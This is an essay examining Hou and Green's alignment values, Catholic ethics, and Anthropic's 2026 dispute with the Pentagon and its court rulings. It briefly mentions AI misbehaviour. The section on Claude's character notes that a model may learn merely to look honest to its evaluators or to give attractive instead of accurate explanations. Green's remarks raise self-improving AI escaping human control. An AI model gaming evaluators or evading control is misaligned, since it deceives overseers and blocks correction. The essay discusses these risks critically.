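Hou and Green sort the 17 United Nations Sustainable Development Goals among the five values as evidence that the values are widely shared. Four goals go under survival (ending poverty, ending hunger, good health and clean water). Five go under sustainable intergenerational existence, including climate action and clean energy. Seven go under society, including gender equality, decent work and peace. One goes under education and none under truth. Hou and Green say that a higher number of goals means more detail, not more importance, and that every goal requires truth because each depends on measuring progress.

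They do the same with the published principles of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. None of the five companies mentions education, and only OpenAI and Salesforce mention anything like long-term survival. Hou and Green still conclude that corporations implicitly support all five values.

This evidence is weak because almost no result could count against the five values. When a value has no entries, Hou and Green say that people take it for granted. They also classify OpenAI's "technical leadership" and Salesforce's "innovation" under truth, although a company can lead or innovate while misleading its customers. The exercise is more useful for finding gaps. For example, an AI company that doesn't mention education might reasonably ask how its products affect students.

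### Four levels of alignment

Earlier in 2023, Hou and Green had asked where in society alignment has to happen. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), they distinguish four levels: individuals and families, organizations, nations, and the whole world. At the global level they ask what human life is for, and suggest "to survive, raise children, live in society, seek the truth". These goals follow Aquinas's order and are nearly the same as the five values in their later paper. There they describe the levels as the form of a solution and the five values as its content.

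Their example is social media moderation. Software flagged over 90% of the videos that YouTube removed between April and June 2022, so the values built into it matter a great deal. A platform earns money by keeping users engaged and shows them more of what they already like, which can isolate them from other opinions. In this case, the organization is not aligned with individuals. American law requires platforms to remove little beyond copyright violations and criminal material, so a company can obey the law and still damage society. The authors cite the attacks on minorities in Myanmar as an example of how the damage can also cross borders.

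The framework helps explain why fixing one level may not be enough. If an oppressive government aligns AI with its own wishes, better alignment makes the oppression more effective. Hou and Green compare the problem to a water balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed. But they don't say which level should prevail in a conflict, and they concede that global rules for content are not feasible. Subsidiarity, with its preference for local decisions, would at least give them a starting point, but they don't use it.

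### Replies to four objections

Hou and Green accept that their theory is centered on human beings. They say it can be extended to other species, because each has its own foundational values, but that someone would then have to settle conflicts between species. They say conscious AI might also have its own values, and that alignment matters because those could clash with ours. They add that nobody should consider this possibility "in a way that undercuts human moral value".

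The qualification from 2018 creates a problem here. If any free and rational material creature can sustain ethics, then conscious machines might sustain it after humans were gone, and human extinction would not end all valuing. Hou and Green rule out that conclusion without refuting it. A Catholic could reply that each person has a worth no successor can replace, but this relies on human dignity rather than the reductio.

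Hou and Green admit that there could be three values instead of five, since sustainable existence is long-term survival and education keeps society going over the long term. There could even be one, as in Jonas. Hou and Green keep five because surviving today and surviving for a thousand years require different things. This is a sensible reason, and it resembles Aquinas's view that many precepts can share one root. The exact number matters little if the list helps people notice what they would otherwise miss.

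Hou and Green respond to the charge of vagueness by pointing out that people apply general rules to particular cases all the time. But people often rely on prudence to do this, and Hou and Green do not explain how a model would acquire it.

They also expect societies to interpret the values differently, and ask only that the interpretations be consistent enough for humanity to continue. They leave open whether an AI system can be aligned across groups with conflicting views. That is a large question to leave open, because chatbots already serve people who disagree about family, religion and government.

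### Objections the paper does not consider

The objections below are not Hou and Green's, nor do they come from a published critic.

Wanting extinction does not seem contradictory. A club can coherently vote to dissolve itself, even though doing so ends its power to vote. Similarly, someone who thinks life contains too much suffering can want a future in which nobody suffers or wants anything. Their wish exists now, before that future arrives, so they may be badly wrong without contradicting themselves.

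Rejecting a value is also different from seeking its opposite. To prove by reductio that people must value education, Hou and Green would have to derive an absurdity from the claim that people need not value it. Instead they derive one from the decision to pursue ignorance. Many people have brought up children well without holding any view about education as a value. The argument could show at most that humanity must not pursue ignorance, which is a much weaker conclusion.

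Even if the argument does show that survival is a condition of all valuing, it doesn't follow that survival is a moral value. Oxygen is also a condition of all human valuing, and people want it only for the sake of living. A better and more modest argument is that anyone who cares about something that needs future people, such as a family, a science or a church, has a reason to want humanity to survive. This won't persuade the pessimist, but it applies to nearly everyone who builds or uses AI, which may be all Hou and Green need as a starting point for alignment.

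The most serious difficulty is that humanity can survive while individuals are mistreated. Slave societies raised children, taught them and lasted for centuries, and a system that refused treatment to people with dementia would not endanger the species. Hou and Green place gender equality and reduced inequality under the value of society, but their proof cannot support those goals, because very unequal societies have survived. They say that the values, interpreted more generously, are also a foundation for individual flourishing, and they welcome human rights as a source of more specific principles. Those principles would protect people with dementia, but they would need their own justification. In Catholic teaching, that justification is human dignity, which the secular paper mentions only in passing, as an idea found in international law.

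### How fast should AI develop?

Even people who agree that humanity must survive may disagree about whether to slow AI down. In 2024 Green wrote that some people wanted slower development and others wanted faster, that each group believed its path was safer, and that it was "unclear" who was right. He compared the situation to an experiment without a control group. He said the Church had taken no direct position beyond teaching that it must "above all protect mankind from self-destruction", which he called "a firm stance in favor of caution". Green's reading of that teaching as a call for caution is his own inference, and someone who wants faster development because they believe AI will prevent pandemics can accept the same teaching.

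On 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published an article on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that the company wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to do this. Gina Christian then presented Green as a supporter of this proposal in *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*, a story for the Catholic agency OSV News. Green's own center, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, posted a notice on its website titled *Catholic Expert Backs Anthropic's Call to Slow Advanced AI Development*.

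Green's quoted remarks are more limited than either headline, and he does not call for a slowdown or a pause in any of them. He said that AI would become "powerful enough to program itself" and warned of "values lock-in", in which the values present at the start carry over to every later model because the machine makes the new versions. Humans might then be unable to control it. "It is very important to get recursive self-improvement right", he said, or it could "spiral out of control". The risk of lock-in makes it more important to get the five values right, because developers could not correct a vague or incomplete list afterwards.

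Green's remark that it was "better to be safe than sorry" was about the Trump administration's 12 June order that Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Green found the order understandable because Mythos had shown strong cyberattack abilities. But he thought the restrictions might be too strict, since they shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, and he said that American businesses should be somewhat concerned about government overreach.

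In *Pope Leo XIV Is the Moral Leader We Need on AI*, an AI and Faith essay on the encyclical, Green and the ethicist Nicholas Hayes-Mota write that neither companies nor regulators have adequately faced the moral questions. They ask everyone to take responsibility for the common good. Green does not call for a slowdown in this essay either.

In September, after these comments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute, which had published Green's 2024 essay, released a statement against the company, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

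## Church teaching in practice: a court brief and work with AI companies

Green stopped short of endorsing a slowdown, but he sided with Anthropic in its lawsuit against the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on those two uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated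 Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Charles Camosy, who had interviewed Green in 2019, asked other Catholic ethicists whether they saw the case as he did. Fourteen scholars supported a brief, he recalled in The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*. They submitted it on 16 March to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the name Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). Camosy, Joseph Vukov, Brian J.A. Boyd and Green wrote its substance. They did not say who wrote which paragraph, so the arguments belong to the group. The signatories spoke for themselves, not for the Church, and disagreed with one another about the wider goals of AI companies.

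### Mass surveillance

The scholars begin with privacy, citing the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which holds that nobody has to reveal the truth to someone with no right to know it. They then ground privacy in human dignity. People confide in each other for the sake of their relationships, and a government that collects their conversations for its own purposes treats those relationships as "mere sources of data". They consider this typical of the technocratic paradigm.

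They also appeal to subsidiarity, the preference for local decisions. Mass surveillance gives the power to watch and judge people to a remote authority that knows little about their lives. Local police and governments, which understand the context better and have to live with the results, lose that power. The scholars add that centralized surveillance can be a step toward totalitarianism.

The passage from the Catechism gives the scholars less support than they need, because it concerns what a speaker owes a listener. A suspect may have a right to stay silent even while the police have a right to investigate. Subsidiarity also gives limited support. It lets a higher body act where local ones are not competent, as when a spy network operates in thirty states, and it gives little reason to object if a city watches all its own residents. The argument depends mostly on dignity, which protects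 people from the city as well as from the Pentagon. But since the scholars accept that privacy is not an absolute right, they need to explain where targeted investigation ends and mass surveillance begins, and they don't.

Anthropic told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy more location records than its staff could read, and a model could use them to trace each person's movements. A promise to obey the law therefore did not satisfy the company. The scholars agree that a legal use of a tool is not always right. They present both of Anthropic's restrictions as a judgment that the technology is not ready, but the company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*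 (2026).

### Autonomous weapons

Jus in bello is the set of just-war rules for conduct in war, chiefly proportionate force and the immunity of noncombatants. The scholars use these rules to reach an absolute conclusion:

1. An act of violence in war is just only if the force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal and respects the immunity of noncombatants.
2. A human being must make a particular judgment on both points.
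3. These judgments require prudence, which is more than "mere pattern matching".
4. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight, so no human makes the judgments.
5. Such a weapon therefore can never meet the conditions of jus in bello.

The scholars say they would reject these weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable", so this argument does not depend on accuracy. They also give reasons that do not depend on Catholic teaching, which they consider important but less authoritative. For instance, autonomous weapons make it unclear who is responsible for a death, and they speed up decisions until no human could take part.

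Anthropic's objection is narrower. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. The scholars agree, and they contrast the weapons with Waymo's self-driving cars, which the company expects to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But if a future model made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic's stated objection would no longer apply, while the scholars would still object.

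The argument depends largely on what counts as a particular judgment. Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy tanks in ten square kilometers of desert for one hour, after checking that no civilians are there. She has judged the target, the place and the likely harm, but she will not approve each strike. If her judgment is enough, an autonomous weapon can satisfy jus in bello, and the scholars are wrong to say that it fails "by definition". If she must approve each strike, naval mines also seem to fail, because a commander lays them without knowing which ships will hit them.

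The scholars require a human judgment "for any violent act", which favors the stricter reading. Yet they object only to weapons without "meaningful human oversight", and the officer could say that her preparations provided it. A reasonable middle position is that someone's judgment must cover the circumstances in which people actually die. Hers covers an hour in an empty desert but would not cover a week in a city, where a family might move into a building after she had approved it as a target. On this view, just-war teaching supports strict limits on the place, the time and the type of target, but not a ban on every autonomous weapon.

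The strongest opposing argument also rests on noncombatant immunity. Frightened and exhausted soldiers kill civilians by mistake. If an autonomous weapon reliably killed fewer civilians, a commander who refused to use it would be accepting extra civilian deaths so that a human could make the decisions. A commander who did use it would still be responsible for that choice.

Camosy gave a possible reply in an interview. He said that people's responsibility for what they do is at the core of the just-war tradition, and that an algorithm cannot be responsible for taking a life. He even doubted that an attack by an autonomous drone swarm should count as war. This argument is stronger than the remark about pattern matching, which progress in AI may soon make irrelevant, because even a system that reasons well can lack accountability. But families in a village might reasonably prefer the weapon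 that is less likely to kill them, and the scholars do not explain why responsibility for each decision should outweigh those lives.

### The government's case

The department objected to a supplier having a say, but it did not argue for letting machines decide whom to kill. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the people should decide how to fight, and that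 a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

The department was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

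Catholics can accept much of the argument from accountability, because national defense is a task for national government. Officials should therefore decide how to fight, but it doesn't follow that a particular company must supply the means. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Camosy compared Anthropic to a Catholic hospital that refuses a federal demand to prescribe contraceptives for birth control. Many readers will think the hospital is wrong. Under his principle, makers may refuse uses they consider immoral, so the public has to tolerate some refusals it dislikes.

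### The rulings

On 8 April 2026, the D.C. Circuit accepted the scholars' brief and declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts later reached opposite results under the two statutes.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company due process, and violated the statute. She noted that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. The day after the department finalized the designation, Michael had told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the department free to choose another vendor.

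On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version. The majority also held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reported that she thought the statute was aimed at subversion and deception, and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions.

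The scholars concluded that Anthropic was a "responsible and moral corporate citizen" and no threat to the supply chain. Under the majority's reading, a company can be both responsible and a threat, so moral praise for its refusal has no legal effect. Henderson's reading leaves more room for the scholars' point because it distinguishes refusal from sabotage by whether the company acts openly.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. That month the case was still open and the designation under the second statute was still in force.

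### A handbook for companies

Most ethical decisions in companies never reach a court. Green co-wrote a guide to them, the 2023 handbook *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies*, with José Roger Flahaux and Ann Skeet. It came from a partnership between the Markkula Center and the Vatican's office for culture.

The procedure begins with a company committing itself to the common good of humanity and the environment. Seven guiding principles, such as respect for human dignity and rights, explain what this involves, and 46 narrower principles turn these into actions for staff. Under dignity and rights, for example, companies should collect no more personal data than they need. A team building a sleep-tracking app could apply this by listing everything the app records and why it needs each item. If nobody can explain why the app needs the user's location, the team would stop collecting it.

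This gives dignity a definite use in an engineering meeting, and an engineer can follow the step without sharing any belief about God. There seems to be no published study that tests whether the handbook changes what companies do, either by comparing companies that adopted it with those that did not or by checking what a product collected before and after such a review. The procedure also depends on managers who want it to work, and they can give up location data more easily than a large contract.

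### Forming Claude's character

Green has also advised Anthropic on the constitution it uses to train Claude. He was one of the outside readers who reviewed the document, and he attended one of the conversations Anthropic held with about 15 religious thinkers in late March 2026 to help refine it. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes the meetings. Green's invitation came through a friend of a friend, after Anthropic had asked for names. He thought the company had realized that its power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom". Anthropic held another meeting in late April, which included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants.

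As Green understands it, Anthropic has recognized that it "can't make a regulation about every single case" that Claude will meet. The company is trying to give the model a disposition to behave well. This resembles virtue ethics, in which a good person relies on stable habits and prudence more than on rules. Suppose two people ask Claude what dose of a sedative is dangerous. One is a nurse checking a chart, and the other has just written that life is not worth living. A prudent adviser would notice the difference, whereas a fixed rule would either deny the nurse an answer or risk helping the other person to die.

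The training also looks a little like practice, because Claude criticizes and revises its own answers. But for Aristotle, a virtuous person does the right thing for its own sake and takes pleasure in it. Good answers alone do not show that a model has any such motive, because it may have learned only to produce what looks honest to its evaluators. In 2018, Green similarly warned that a system might learn to give attractive explanations instead of accurate ones.

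People form their characters partly through their own choices and have to live with the results. Anthropic chooses Claude's training and can change it in the next version. The D.C. Circuit considered this power a risk to the department. It also matters to ordinary users, because anyone who relies on Claude's good character is also relying on Anthropic's.

Dispositions are harder to check than rules. If a company promises that its model will never state a dangerous dose, a single counterexample proves that it broke the promise. But a company that promises good judgment can defend almost any answer as a judgment about the case. Anthropic itself relied on two flat prohibitions when it dealt with the Pentagon. Green can accept both methods, since Catholic ethics has long combined the virtues with absolute prohibitions.

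### The dispute over ethics washing

Green denied that Anthropic was ethics washing, which means using a show of moral concern to improve a company's reputation. "It's sincere, from what I can tell," he told Scientific American. He argued that religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts that it is useful to guess whether executives mean what they say. She would rather ask whether their actions are ethical, whatever their intentions, and look at the incentives in their business model. She also worries that religious language in Silicon Valley encourages a tribal mentality that is hard to reason with, and that it helps leaders inspire obedience.

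Green's reply does not answer Véliz, because a sincere company may still ignore advice that would cost it money. Green says the people at his meeting were eager to listen but unsure what to "do with this information". By Véliz's standard, the best evidence for Anthropic is that it refused the Pentagon's terms. Judge Lin accepted evidence that the government's measures could have cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the refusal came about a month before the March meetings, so it cannot show that religious advice changed anything. If Anthropic changed the constitution and attributed the change to these conversations, that would be better evidence, especially if the change made Claude less profitable.

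Green both advised Anthropic and supported it in court. The scholars submitted their brief shortly before the March meetings and filed the final version on 22 April. In the March brief, they declared that no one but themselves and their lawyers had written or funded it, and they denied any general partiality to Anthropic. The declaration does not cover other ties to the company, and the brief's short biography of Green does not mention his work with it.

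Green's connection to Anthropic does not weaken the arguments about surveillance and weapons, which readers can judge for themselves. It matters more when he vouches for the company's sincerity, because readers cannot check his account of what happened and have to rely on his independence.
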